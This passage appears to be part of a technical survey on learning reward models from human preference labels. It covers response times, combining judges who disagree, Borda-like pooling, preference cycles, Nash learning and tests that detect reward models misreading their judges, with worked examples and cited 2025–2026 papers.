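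Two papers from May 2026 turn this into theory about what choices can't settle. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, consider a crowd of anonymous judges who want different things and may answer only once each. Suppose 75% prefer A by 0.5 and 25% prefer B by 2. On average the crowd prefers B, by 0.125. But with $a$ at 1, A gets 55% of the choices. Choices alone can't reveal the average preference. Echenique and colleagues prove that choices and times together can, because each answer can be weighted by a function of its time so that the weighted answers average out to the true mean. (Whether the mean is the right target is a question about combining judges.)

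Their method assumes that all the judges share one threshold and estimates it from how rare very fast answers are. On simulated data and on real choices between money sooner and money later, it did as well as a method that was given the threshold, while the method that used only choices stopped improving. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves that a model that has to adapt to a new kind of judge from a few examples can do so for every possible judge if it has response times, but not if it has only choices.

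Real times are messier than the theory. People read at different speeds, and long answers take longer to read. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, avoid exact formulas and use only the order of times within one judge's work. If $s_1, \dots, s_k$ are the differences in score between the chosen and rejected outputs, from the judge's fastest answer to the slowest, the program maximises

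$$\prod_{j=1}^{k} \frac{e^{s_j}}{1 + \sum_{i=j}^{k} e^{s_i}}$$

This favours scores that differ most between the two options when judges answered fastest. With a single comparison, the method reduces to Bradley-Terry, so a developer can mix timed and untimed data. In simulations where judges worked at different speeds, the method matched Bradley-Terry using 61% to 83% as much data.

None of these papers tested real response times on language model outputs. Li and colleagues fitted their model to three datasets of people's choices and response times, then ran simulations from the fitted values. Sawarni and colleagues used about 500,000 real image comparisons but generated both the choices and the times by formula. Kaufmann and colleagues' language test measured preference strength by agreement between judges instead of response time. Echenique and colleagues note that the standard datasets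 don't record response times.

Judges' thresholds are also hard to measure in crowd work. Li and colleagues warn that workers' attention varies. Workers paid by the pair have a reason to hurry, and a method that assumes they all share a threshold would treat hasty answers as confident ones.

Even perfectly measured response times don't solve the problem from the start of this section. In the drift-diffusion model, evidence builds up slowly both when the judge hardly cares and when the judge cares a great deal but can't tell which dose is right. Both judges are slow and inconsistent, so the learner assigns both pairs a small difference in reward. The reader who trusts a confident tone is a worse problem, because they may answer quickly and wrongly, and the method then treats the mistake as a strong preference. Before using response times to measure strength of preference, a developer could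 time judges on questions with known answers. If the fast answers are wrong as often as the slow ones, speed shows only how sure the judges felt.

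## Combining judges who disagree

Suppose ten judges compare two answers about a drug, and seven choose A while three choose B. The three may be wrong, or they may have noticed an error in A that the others missed. They may also have read the question differently or want something different from an answer. A developer can't tell which from the labels alone, but the right response depends on it. The developer should follow the majority if the three are wrong and follow the three if they are right. If the judges want different things, a single score may not serve everybody.

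Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out how much of this the labels can settle. Suppose a large crowd splits evenly between two outputs. At least three situations fit:

| What lies behind the split | Two different judges disagree | One judge, asked twice, disagrees with themselves | Judges who would answer "neither" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every judge is torn | 50% | 50% | 0% |
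| Half firmly prefer A, half firmly prefer B | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference, so all guess | 50% | 50% | 100% |

If judges are anonymous and have to choose, all three situations produce the same data. Asking the same judge twice picks out the firm split, and offering "neither" picks out the guessers. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the gap between the first two percentages measures lasting disagreement. If a choice of A counts as +1 and a choice of B as −1, and $\tau$ is the variance between judges in their average answer, then

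$$P(\text{different judges disagree}) - P(\text{same judge disagrees}) = \frac{\tau}{2}$$

For the firm split, the gap is 50 points and $\tau$ is 1, its highest value. The formula assumes that a judge answers afresh the second time, so a judge who remembers the first answer and repeats it will look firmer than they are.

Even a perfect measure of lasting disagreement doesn't reveal whether judges have different values or make consistent mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone isn't enough to distinguish the two. Developers therefore have to assume one or the other, and the two main families of methods are based on opposite assumptions.

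### Weighting judges by reliability

One family assumes that all judges want the same thing and differ only in how often they get it right. The best-known example is Crowd-BT, which Chen and colleagues published in 2013. As *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* describes it, Crowd-BT takes the formula for flipped labels and gives each judge $k$ a separate reliability $q_k$:

$$P_k(A \succ B) = q_k\,\sigma(r_A - r_B) + (1-q_k)\,\sigma(r_B - r_A)$$

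A judge with $q_k = 1$ follows Bradley-Terry. With $q_k = 0.5$, the formula gives 50% whatever the scores are, so that judge's labels don't affect the fit. With $q_k = 0$, the judge reports the opposite of what the scores predict, and the program can learn by reversing their labels.

The program has no answer key, so it estimates each judge's reliability from agreement. It computes a set of scores from all the judges' labels, gives more weight to judges who agree with those scores, and then updates the scores using the new weights. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* uses this method.

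*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* uses a simpler formula, $\sigma(\alpha_k(r_A - r_B))$, in which the trust value $\alpha_k$ works like a rationality parameter for each judge, except that it can be negative. The researchers trained simulated robots on labels from four simulated judges, one of whom always leaned towards the worse behaviour. On one robot-arm task, the method succeeded about 85% of the time, and an agent trained on the true reward succeeded 100% of the time. A standard method that weighted every judge equally hardly ever succeeded.

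A judge who is consistently wrong can be more useful than one who guesses. On a walking task with two reliable judges, two who guessed and one who tended to choose the wrong option, the agent scored 533 after 500 comparisons. When the fifth judge guessed too, the agent scored 263. But real non-experts are rarely wrong about everything. When the researchers simulated a judge who tended to choose the wrong option only some of the time, the method mostly ignored that judge instead of reversing the labels.

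The method also needs the reliable judges to outnumber the reversed ones. Changing the sign of every score and every trust value leaves all the predictions the same, so the labels alone can't show which version is right. The researchers start every score at zero, which lets the majority decide the direction. The method found the right direction in all 200 runs with three reliable judges and one reversed, and the wrong direction in all 200 runs with one reliable judge and three reversed. When the scores began at large random values instead, the method was right only 36% of the time, even with three reliable judges.

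There is also evidence from real crowd workers, though they sorted texts into categories rather than comparing them. *REALM* (Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues, 2026) treats each label as a mixture of the language model's own prediction and a random guess, and learns the mixture for each worker while training the model. On three datasets, the method beat the strongest alternative in all 12 configurations, by 2.9 percentage points on average. It also works when each text has only one label, which makes a majority vote impossible, because the method can compare a worker's labels with what the model has learned from similar texts.

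The gain would probably be smaller on an ordinary crowd, because Ghiasvand and colleagues built each pool only from the workers who agreed most and least with the correct labels. The method usually still helped when they simulated workers who made predictable mistakes. But each of those workers made a different mistake, so the simulation didn't test the case where reliability weighting works worst, which is when many judges make the same one.

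### When most judges share a mistake

Suppose seven non-experts and three experts each judge the same 100 pairs of answers. The experts all pick the better answer every time. The non-experts all pick it on 70 pairs, but a shared misconception leads them all to pick the worse answer on the other 30. Because the non-experts are the majority, a program that rates judges by how often they agree with the majority gives the non-experts a reliability of 100% and the experts 70%, the reverse of their actual accuracy.

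Weighting then does more harm than a plain vote. On a disputed pair, an unweighted fit puts the worse answer ahead by ln(7/3) = 0.85. A weighted vote multiplies each judge's vote by the logarithm of the odds that the judge is right. If the top reliability is set to 99% to avoid infinite weights, each non-expert counts for 4.6 and each expert for 0.85, so the worse answer wins by 32.2 to 2.5. The program goes from a 70–30 split to near certainty that the worse answer is better. With the true reliabilities, the experts would win by 13.8 to 5.9 despite being outnumbered.

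The program chooses the wrong explanation by a wide margin. The judges made 90 mistakes in total, all by the experts, if the majority is right, and 210 if the experts are right. When each judge has a single error rate, the explanation that the majority is right fits the labels better by 244 units of log-loss, and doubling the number of pairs doubles that difference.

Letting reliability vary by topic makes things worse here, even though expertise does vary by topic. If the 30 disputed pairs all concern drug doses, the experts disagree with the majority on every dose question. A method that can reverse labels would treat the experts as always wrong about doses and count their reversed answers as further votes for the misconception.

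As with a single judge's errors, correcting the misconception requires information from outside the labels. Pairs with known answers help only if they cover the topic of the misconception. Every judge would correctly answer ten check questions drawn from the 70 easy pairs, but on ten drawn from the disputed 30, the experts would get all ten right and the non-experts none. If nobody knows which topics the misconception covers, a developer could ask a specialist to examine a sample of pairs on which a small group of judges consistently agree with one another and disagree with everyone else.

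The three dissenters would also get a reliability of 70% if they were non-experts who prefer shorter answers, because their unusual taste would count against them. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* warns that reversing the labels of such judges could override valid preferences.

### How the standard fit pools different values

The second family of methods assumes that judges know what they want but want different things. Most reward models ignore who gave each label, so this section first explains what ordinary Bradley-Terry fitting does with these judges' labels.

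Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" for anything that affects a judge's choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the judge's identity, mood or instructions. The near-copies example relied on the standard fit ranking outputs by their average win rate when the data cover all pairs equally. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fit pools judgments across hidden contexts in the same way, which is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count.

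The reason lies in the loss. At its minimum, a small change in any score makes no difference, and for output A this condition works out as

$$\sum_{b \neq A} \sigma(r_A - r_b) = \sum_{b \neq A} P(A \succ b)$$

This equation leaves out the small penalty on large scores. The left side adds up the win rates that the scores predict for A, and the right side adds up A's actual win rates among the judges. A higher score always means a higher predicted total, so the output with the highest actual total must get the highest score.

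This rule can overrule a majority. Suppose 60% of judges rank three answers A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to both B and C.

| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | | 20% |

B has the highest average, so the fit ranks B first. The scores are 0.31 for B, 0 for A and −1.24 for C. They predict that judges choose A over B 42% of the time, but the actual rate is 60%.

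Every judge ranks B first or second, while 40% rank A last. If those judges strongly dislike A, B may well be the better compromise. But, as with the near-copies, the winner depends on a third answer. Without C, the fit puts A first.

The rule also gives judges a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% claimed to rank the answers A, C, B, the averages would become 60% for A, 50% for C and 40% for B, and A would win. Crowd workers who don't know how the program uses their answers have little to gain from this and are unlikely to try it, but an organised group of users rating a public chatbot might.

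Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) show in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that a small change in how often judges see an answer can change the result. In one of their examples, two equally large groups disagree about which of two answers is best. A third answer makes up 2% of the options that judges see. Raising its share to 4% changes which of the first two ranks higher, even with unlimited data. Direct Preference Optimization has the same weakness.

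The Borda count can also favour answers that nobody strongly prefers. In another example from the same paper, one of three equally large groups strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and the third slightly prefers medium ones. Long and short summaries are each worth 1.33 on average, and medium ones are worth 1. But medium summaries rank first because they beat each of the others in 50.3% of comparisons.

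Both examples depend on how much people care, which comparisons record poorly. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid scheme for poorer students. Suppose that reading about it is worth −1 to each well-off user and 10 to each of the 20% who need the money. On average, mentioning the grant is worth 1.2 more than leaving it out. But if every user picks the answer they prefer, 80% choose the one without it. The split would be the same if reading about the grant were worth only 0.1 to the poorer students, so no program can recover the average value from the choices. Shirali and colleagues prove that this remains impossible, in general, when the judges are anonymous and make Bradley-Terry errors. Echenique and colleagues fill this gap with response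 times.

The standard fit ranks outputs by their true average if hidden context moves every output's value by random amounts drawn from the same well-behaved distribution. Differences in taste that affect all outputs about equally therefore don't distort this ranking. The errors come from outputs such as the Pell Grant answer, which matter much more to some people than to others.

### Giving each output a range of values

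Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that the reward model should output a range of values for each answer instead of one score. In the simpler of their two versions, answer A gets a mean $\mu_A$ and a spread $s_A$, and the predicted choice is

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. If the means are 2 apart and both spreads are 0.5, the formula predicts that 99.8% of judges choose A. If both spreads are 2, it predicts 76%. The other version assigns a probability to each of several evenly spaced values, so it can represent an answer that some people love and others hate.

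The researchers tested the idea on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, in which some judges compared answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. Mixing the two sets creates a hidden context, because the reward model gets no information about which standard a judge used. The researchers then used jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, to count how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. The cautious versions in the table score each answer at the bottom 1% of its range.

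| Reward model | Labels | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Several values | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Several values, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

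The ranges helped only when the researchers scored answers cautiously. Without that, both versions did worse than the standard model. Cautious scoring cut the rate from 25.1% to as low as 13.4%, but lowered accuracy by about two points. The researchers tested only the reward models and didn't train a chatbot on them. Cautious scoring also in effect gives a veto to whoever likes an answer least, which makes sense if they think the answer is dangerous, but much less if they think it is too long.

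The ranges are also meant to reveal how much hidden context a dataset contains. The researchers calculated the share of the variation in value that the answers themselves explain. For the mean-and-spread version, it was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels and 0.53 for the mixture. The other version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both versions detected the mixing, but 0.53 was the result for the mixture in one and for the harmlessness labels alone in the other. A developer can therefore use the measure to compare datasets, but not to certify that one dataset is free of hidden context.

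Another weakness is that the formula treats the values of two answers as independent, although the same person judges both. Suppose half of all judges value A at 10.1 and B at 10, and the other half value A at 0.1 and B at 0. Everybody prefers A. A model that had both ranges exactly right, but drew the two values separately, would predict that only 75% do. If a developer can record the context, which here is the question each judge was answering, it is simpler to train separate reward models and decide openly how to combine them.

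### Why pairs can hide groups of judges

If the context isn't on record, a program may not be able to find the groups from anonymous pairwise labels. Suppose half the judges rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair splits 50–50, and B is everyone's second choice. If half the judges instead rank them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B, the pairwise data are identical, but A is everyone's second choice.

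A ranking of all three answers resolves this, because it shows which answer is in the middle. Raheja and Pochhi report more generally that when judges belong to unknown groups, rankings of three or more responses are necessary to identify the groups. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) credits Chidambaram and colleagues with a similar argument for richer feedback. With such data, a program can alternate between estimating which group each judge belongs to and training a separate policy for each group.

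Keeping a record of who gave each label can achieve much the same thing. A judge who prefers A to B also prefers B to C in the first crowd, but prefers C to B in the second. Two linked comparisons from each judge are enough to tell these crowds apart, and a developer can link them at no extra cost by storing an anonymous number for each judge.

Shirali and colleagues use linked labels to correct the fit without finding the groups at all. Suppose half the judges prefer A by 2 and half are indifferent, so the average preference is 1. Judges choose A 69% of the time, and the standard fit infers a difference of only 0.80. The paper's correction adds a term for how much judges vary:

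$$P(A \succ B) \approx \sigma(d) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma''(d)\,\text{Var}$$

Here $d$ is the average preference, Var is the variance of preferences between judges, and $\sigma''$ is the second derivative of the logistic function. With the true variance of 1, the corrected estimate is 1.03. Common estimation methods can't learn the variance from anonymous labels, but learning it is possible when each comparison comes with another from the same judge. The correction is an approximation that becomes less accurate as judges differ more.

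Someone still has to decide how to combine the groups. Shirali and colleagues argue for the average reward, on the grounds that most other rules aren't well defined. Suppose one group values A at 3 and B at 1, and another values A at 1.5 and B at 2. A rule that maximizes the worse-off group's value picks A, because A's lowest value is 1.5 and B's is 1. Adding 5 to both of the first group's values doesn't change that group's choices, which depend only on the difference between the values. But the rule now picks B, because B's lowest value is 2 and A's is still 1.5. The average is higher for A in both cases.

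But the average also has a hidden weighting, because fitted differences are larger for judges who answer more consistently, as the greeting and prescription examples in the last section showed. A group of careful judges will therefore seem to care more than a group of hurried ones, and will have more influence on the average. If the non-experts in one group find the task harder, they lose influence for that reason alone.

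### Preferences that go round in a circle

A crowd's preferences can form a circle, like those of the judge comparing Hopper clips, even if every member is consistent. Suppose a third of judges rank the answers A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Two-thirds then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. This is called a Condorcet cycle. As with the clips, Bradley-Terry gives all three answers the same score.

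Nobody seems to have a good measurement of how common such cycles are in real preference data. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that with only three judges, a cycle somewhere among the answers becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows. The chance is much lower for small sets. If three judges rank three answers at random, a cycle appears one time in 18 on average. Judges who share some of their tastes should produce fewer cycles.

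Counting cycles in existing data would be difficult. Many public datasets have only two responses to each prompt, and two responses can't form a cycle. When there are three responses and each pair has one label, mistakes alone can create a cycle. If the responses are equally good and judges guess, the three labels form a cycle 25% of the time.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, replace the single score with a list of numbers. In the smallest version, each answer gets two numbers, $(x, y)$, which can be drawn as an arrow. The log-odds that judges prefer A to B are

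$$s(A \succ B) = x_A\,y_B - y_A\,x_B$$

If $y$ is 1 for every answer, this reduces to $x_A - x_B$, which is Bradley-Terry. But three arrows of length 0.89, pointing 120 degrees apart, reproduce the two-thirds majorities of the cycle exactly. Longer lists can represent any pattern of pairwise preferences. The model still processes each answer only once, whereas a program that reads two answers side by side has to process every pair.

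This general preference model predicted every choice correctly on data that the researchers had arranged into cycles, while Bradley-Terry predicted 50% to 63% of them. The researchers made the cycles by rule, for example by letting honesty decide one comparison and helpfulness the next, so the test shows that the model can represent cycles but not that people choose in cycles. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the general preference model scored 82.3% and Bradley-Terry 74.9% with a small language model. With a larger one, the gap was smaller, at 91.9% and 90.6%.

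The results after training are less encouraging. Zhang and colleagues trained a chatbot for three rounds with each kind of preference model, using two sizes of model and two training methods. GPT-4 Turbo compared the chatbot's answers with its own. The chatbot trained with the general preference model had the higher win rate in all four final comparisons, but its answers were also longer, in one case averaging 3,249 tokens (word fragments) against 1,969. When the win rates were adjusted for length, the chatbot trained with the Bradley-Terry model was ahead in all four.

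A preference model without single scores also needs a different training goal, because there may be no best answer. Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues introduced, looks for a policy that no other policy can beat more than half the time. If $\pi^*$ is that policy and $\pi$ is any other,

$$P(\text{an answer from } \pi^* \succ \text{an answer from } \pi) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}$$

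In the cycle, the solution is to give each answer a third of the time. Any policy that favoured one answer would lose to a policy that favoured the answer people prefer to it. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) includes an example in which the best mixture is less even, with two answers each given 5/12 of the time and the third 1/6. Direct Preference Optimization never finds that mixture.

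In the earlier example, where 60% rank the answers A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A, Nash learning always gives A, because A beats everything else 60% of the time. Adding or removing C makes no difference. But two people in five now always get the answer they like least, which Bradley-Terry's compromise would have spared them. (In practice, the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model softens both results.)

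*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (Koriyama and Liang, 2026) argues that Nash learning is too pessimistic because it prepares for the worst possible opponent. Koriyama and Liang instead suggest a chain of replacements, in which the system starts with one answer, draws another with a bias towards answers that people prefer to the current one, and repeats. They prove that when preferences are nearly free of cycles, both methods give results close to ordinary training on a reward model. The first step of each method nearly matches training on an average-preference score, and almost all of the remaining correction comes in the second.

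So if real preferences are nearly free of cycles, dropping the single score gains little. It also doesn't correct mistakes that most judges share. If most judges prefer the confident wrong answer, a general preference model records that preference, and Nash learning trains the system to give that answer. Mixing answers can also be dangerous if what varies from user to user is the dose of a drug rather than the style of the reply.

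### Can Bradley-Terry be defended?

Micha (2025), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, argues that Bradley-Terry wrongly treats judges as noisy observers of one shared truth, when on many questions they legitimately disagree. Micha points to two basic requirements from social choice theory, the study of how to combine people's preferences. If every judge ranks A above B, the scores should too. If some ranking matches the majority's preference on every pair, the scores should reproduce that ranking. When the reward has to be a weighted sum of fixed features, Bradley-Terry can fail both requirements. With unrestricted scores, it meets the first but can still fail the second, as it did when it put B ahead of A.

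Xiao and colleagues argue that the method works so well in practice, despite failing such tests, because developers usually pay for only one label per pair. Each recorded win rate is then 0% or 100%, and an answer's average win rate is the share of rivals it beat. An answer that beat every rival must have the highest average, so the fit puts it first. If the labels form a complete ranking without cycles, the fit reproduces that ranking too.

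The theorem is correct, but it applies to the winner in the recorded labels, which may not be the crowd's favourite. If a different random judge from the 60–40 crowd labels each pair, A beats both rivals 36% of the time and B does so 40% of the time. In the other 24%, the labels form a cycle and all three answers tie. So B is still slightly more likely than A to come first.

The theorem also treats each answer's score as separate from all others, whereas a real reward model pools judgements of similar answers to similar prompts. If thousands of prompts offer the same kind of choice, with one label per pair, A-type answers beat B-type answers in 60% of the training comparisons, and the model again ranks them by Borda count. Having one label per pair therefore explains the method's success only partly, at best. Another explanation is that most people may agree on many of the comparisons.

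Xiao and colleagues call the benefit largely incidental, a result of tight budgets. For developers who can afford several labels per pair, they propose taking a majority vote on each pair and fitting the scores to the winners. This ranks answers by how many rivals they beat (Copeland's rule) and puts A first in the 60–40 example. Where choosing a single winner would be unfair to people who prefer another answer, they suggest a different goal. If 60% of people prefer one answer and 40% another, the system could give the first answer 60% of the time and the second 40% of the time.

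Majority voting discards the size of each majority, so a pair that splits 51–49 counts the same as one that splits 99–1. This may be acceptable when the judges differ in taste, but when they differ in knowledge, it removes the only sign that something is wrong. If only the three dissenting judges in the drug example noticed the dangerous dose, a majority vote would treat the 7–3 split in favor of the wrong answer as if all ten had chosen it.

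## Testing whether the reward model has misread its judges

Developers usually test a reward model on held-out labels, which are comparisons they set aside before fitting it. Accuracy is the share of these comparisons in which the model gives the judge's choice the higher score. This test can detect a model that has merely memorised its training data. It can't detect a mistake that the judges share, because the same kind of judge made the held-out labels.

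Suppose a reward model matches 95% of held-out crowd labels, and better-informed judges would reverse 20% of those labels. The model agrees with the informed judges when it matches a sound label or misses an unsound one. If its misses fall evenly, that happens on

$$0.95 \times 0.80 + 0.05 \times 0.20 = 0.77$$

or 77% of pairs. The figure would be 85% if every miss fell on an unsound label, and 75% if every miss fell on a sound one. A model that agreed with the informed judges on every pair would match only 80% of the crowd labels, so a developer who chose between the two models by held-out accuracy would pick the worse one.

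Several other tests can find what accuracy misses, and the cheapest ones come first below.

### Repeating and swapping pairs

Showing judges the same pair twice helps estimate the highest accuracy any model could reach. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated 74% of their "much better" choices, and the paper describes its model's 73% accuracy as approaching that consistency. But the ceiling on accuracy can be higher than the repeat rate. If judges pick their favourite 85% of the time on every pair, their two choices match about 74% of the time, but a perfect model would predict 85% of their choices. If they are certain about some pairs and guess on the rest, a perfect model would predict only 74%. The ceiling therefore lies between 74% and 85%, or in a wider range once we account for the 74% coming from only 46 repeats. A model that scores well above the ceiling has probably seen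 the test pairs during training.

Asking judges to repeat a comparison reveals unstable answers, which Ghafouri and colleagues found in ratings, but it doesn't reveal mistakes that judges make consistently. A judge who trusts a confident tone today will probably still trust it three days later.

Swapping the order of the two outputs shows whether an evaluator favours one position. Order can't affect a reward model that scores each output separately, but some evaluators read both outputs together. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) corrects its earlier version, which reported that a small evaluator picked the human-preferred reply in 95.2% of pairs. The test had always put the preferred reply first. In a rerun, the evaluator's accuracy was 94.9% in that order and 19.2% with the replies swapped. In 76% of pairs, it favoured whichever reply came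 first. When Kirin averaged its scores over both orders, accuracy was 64.7%.

In the earlier version, Kirin checked for order effects by swapping 100 pairs. The scores moved in opposite directions, with a correlation of −0.94, which showed that the evaluator responded to content. But a fixed bonus for coming first leaves the correlation unchanged, so the check could not detect one. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that reversing the order lowered one reward model's score from 75.8 to 29.6 on a test of instruction following.

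Human judges need the same test. If they favour the left-hand output, this only adds noise when the program shuffles the sides, but if one system's outputs always appear on the left, the reward model will learn to favour that system. Swapping the sides can't detect a preference for a certain length or tone, because an output keeps its length and tone on either side.

### Relabelling a sample

The direct test for a shared mistake is to have better-informed judges relabel a random sample of held-out pairs without seeing the crowd's answers. They could be specialists, or ordinary people with more time and a search engine. To estimate a reversal rate of around 20% to within 4 percentage points, with 95% confidence, a developer needs

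$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.2 \times 0.8}{0.04^2} \approx 384$$

pairs. About 400 is enough whether the dataset contains a hundred thousand comparisons or ten million. Halving the margin takes four times as many.

This averages over all topics. If 2% of the questions are about drug doses, a sample of 400 will contain about eight of them, too few to reveal much about a misconception confined to doses. Any topic on which non-experts are likely to make the same mistake needs its own sample.

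Informed judges make mistakes too. If they choose wrongly on 5% of pairs at random, a true reversal rate of 20% will look like 23%, and a flawless crowd will appear to be wrong 5% of the time. If two informed judges label the same part of the sample, the results show how often they disagree. The test misses any error that informed judges share with the crowd. It can also count a difference in taste as a mistake, for example when patients prefer the plainer of two correct explanations and doctors prefer the fuller one.

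### Comparing predicted and observed choice rates

When a calibrated reward model gives a response an 80% chance of being chosen, judges choose it about 80% of the time. To test calibration, a developer groups held-out pairs by predicted chance and counts how often judges chose the favored response in each group. With 100 pairs in the 80% group, the observed rate has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points.

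Calibration can detect a choice model with the wrong shape. If the fitted scores predict near-unanimity on some pairs but judges split 97 to 3, the formula probably needs to allow for random answers. A model that overfits its training data will also be too confident.

Errors in opposite directions can cancel in overall figures, so it helps to repeat the test within each topic, group of judges and type of pair. In the earlier 60–40 example, each answer's average predicted win rate was exactly right, even though the fit gave A a 42% chance of beating B and the real rate was 60%.

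But even perfect calibration doesn't rule out a shared mistake. In the example of the polished wrong answer, the fitted difference of 0.39 matched the judges' choices exactly, although the true difference was 2.5.

A looser check is whether the model is more accurate when it is more confident. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, accuracy rose from 73% on all pairs to 84% on the half where the model was most confident, and to 89% on the top quarter. The model's confidence was therefore informative, but this doesn't show that its predicted percentages were right.

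### Changing only the surface

To find out whether a reward model relies on length, tone or formatting, a developer can rewrite an output so that only that feature changes. *DynaCF* (2026) gives a simple way to measure the effect. Write $y^+$ for the chosen output, $y^-$ for the rejected one and $\tilde{y}$ for a plainer version of the chosen output with the same content. The two margins are

$$m = r(y^+) - r(y^-), \qquad \tilde{m} = r(\tilde{y}) - r(y^-)$$

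The test records the size of the change, $|m - \tilde{m}|$, and whether $\tilde{m}$ is negative, meaning the preference has flipped. If removing bold type and headings cuts the margin from 1.2 to 0.2, most of the apparent preference came from formatting, and the predicted share of judges choosing that output falls from 77% to 55%.

A change in score doesn't prove a misreading, because people may like headings. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the two features with the largest weights were extra headings and extra length. People therefore need to judge the altered pairs too. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared models' preferences with people's by exaggerating one feature at a time, for instance by padding a concise answer with redundant phrases. The models' preferences conflicted with the human majority's in 39.4% of evaluations.

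Rewriting a reply can change more than intended. For example, padding may bury the main point. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses unaltered replies instead. It collects 1,000 pairs from public Arena data in which people rejected the longer reply, which was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and at least as heavily formatted. A model that always favoured the shorter reply would get a perfect score on these pairs, so a developer also needs pairs in which people chose the longer one.

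Those pairs matter because removing a bias can create the opposite error. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work by Bu and colleagues on two ways of correcting for length. Both weakened the link between length and reward, but also lowered accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where judges favoured the longer response.

If non-experts and the reward model both favour the more confident-sounding of two equally correct answers, this test shows no conflict. The judges may like the tone, or they may think it signals accuracy. Telling them that both answers are correct and asking again would help show which explanation is right.

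### Looking for cycles

Single scores can't form a cycle, so the developer has to look for cycles in the judges' choices. This usually means collecting new labels for all three comparisons in a sample of triples.

Some cycles will appear by chance. If the fitted scores predict that judges choose A over B 75% of the time, B over C 75% of the time and A over C 90% of the time, three independent labels will form a cycle in

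$$0.75 \times 0.75 \times 0.10 + 0.25 \times 0.25 \times 0.90 = 11\%$$

of cases. A rate well above the predicted one suggests that judges switch between qualities from one comparison to the next, or that groups of judges want different things. Asking the same judge for all three comparisons helps to tell these apart. A low rate is weak reassurance, because judges who always choose the most confident answer never produce a cycle.

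### Is the right order enough?

Sun, Shen and Ton argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model doesn't need accurate probabilities. It only needs order consistency, which means that for any two outputs with different true rewards,

$$\big(\hat{r}_1 - \hat{r}_2\big)\big(r_1 - r_2\big) > 0$$

where $r$ is the true reward and $\hat{r}$ the learned one. Any learned reward that stretches or squeezes the true one without changing the order passes. This is clearly enough for best-of-N sampling, in which a system writes N answers and the reward model picks the top one.

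Knowing the correct order of the outputs is not always enough when a system has to trade one output against another. If three outputs are worth 0, 4 and 10, giving the best and worst equally often averages 5, which is better than always giving the middle one. If they are worth 0, 6 and 10, always giving the middle one is better, although the order is the same.

If only the order of the outputs matters, the developer can replace Bradley-Terry with any standard classifier, such as a decision tree. The developer splits each comparison into two examples, one labelled "won" and one labelled "lost", and trains the classifier to predict the label from a single output. The predicted log-odds of winning are that output's score. But the label doesn't reflect how good the other output was, so an excellent answer that lost to a superb one is labelled "lost", just as a poor answer would be.

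The same reasoning led the researchers to question why judges compare only answers to the same prompt. Two answers from one system are often about equally good, so the better one is hard to pick. Answers to different prompts differ more in quality on average, so judges mislabel fewer pairs. In one of the paper's calculations, judges label 67.5% of pairs correctly, and doubling the spread in quality raises this to 77.8%.

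Sun and colleagues tested these ideas in more than 12,000 runs, with six language models, two datasets, between 5,000 and 40,000 labels, and error rates from 5% to 38%. They scored each reward model by the quality of the answer it rated highest out of 500. Classifiers generally did better than Bradley-Terry models, and their performance fell less as errors increased, but Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong. Comparing answers to different prompts worked better than comparing answers to the same prompt, especially when the answers to each prompt were similar in quality.

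The judges were all simulated. Existing reward models supplied the true rewards, and the judges made random errors, which became rarer as the difference in reward grew. Such a judge can compare a poem with a tax calculation as easily as it can compare two poems, whereas a person may have no view about whether the poem or the calculation is better, or may prefer the answer to the more interesting question.

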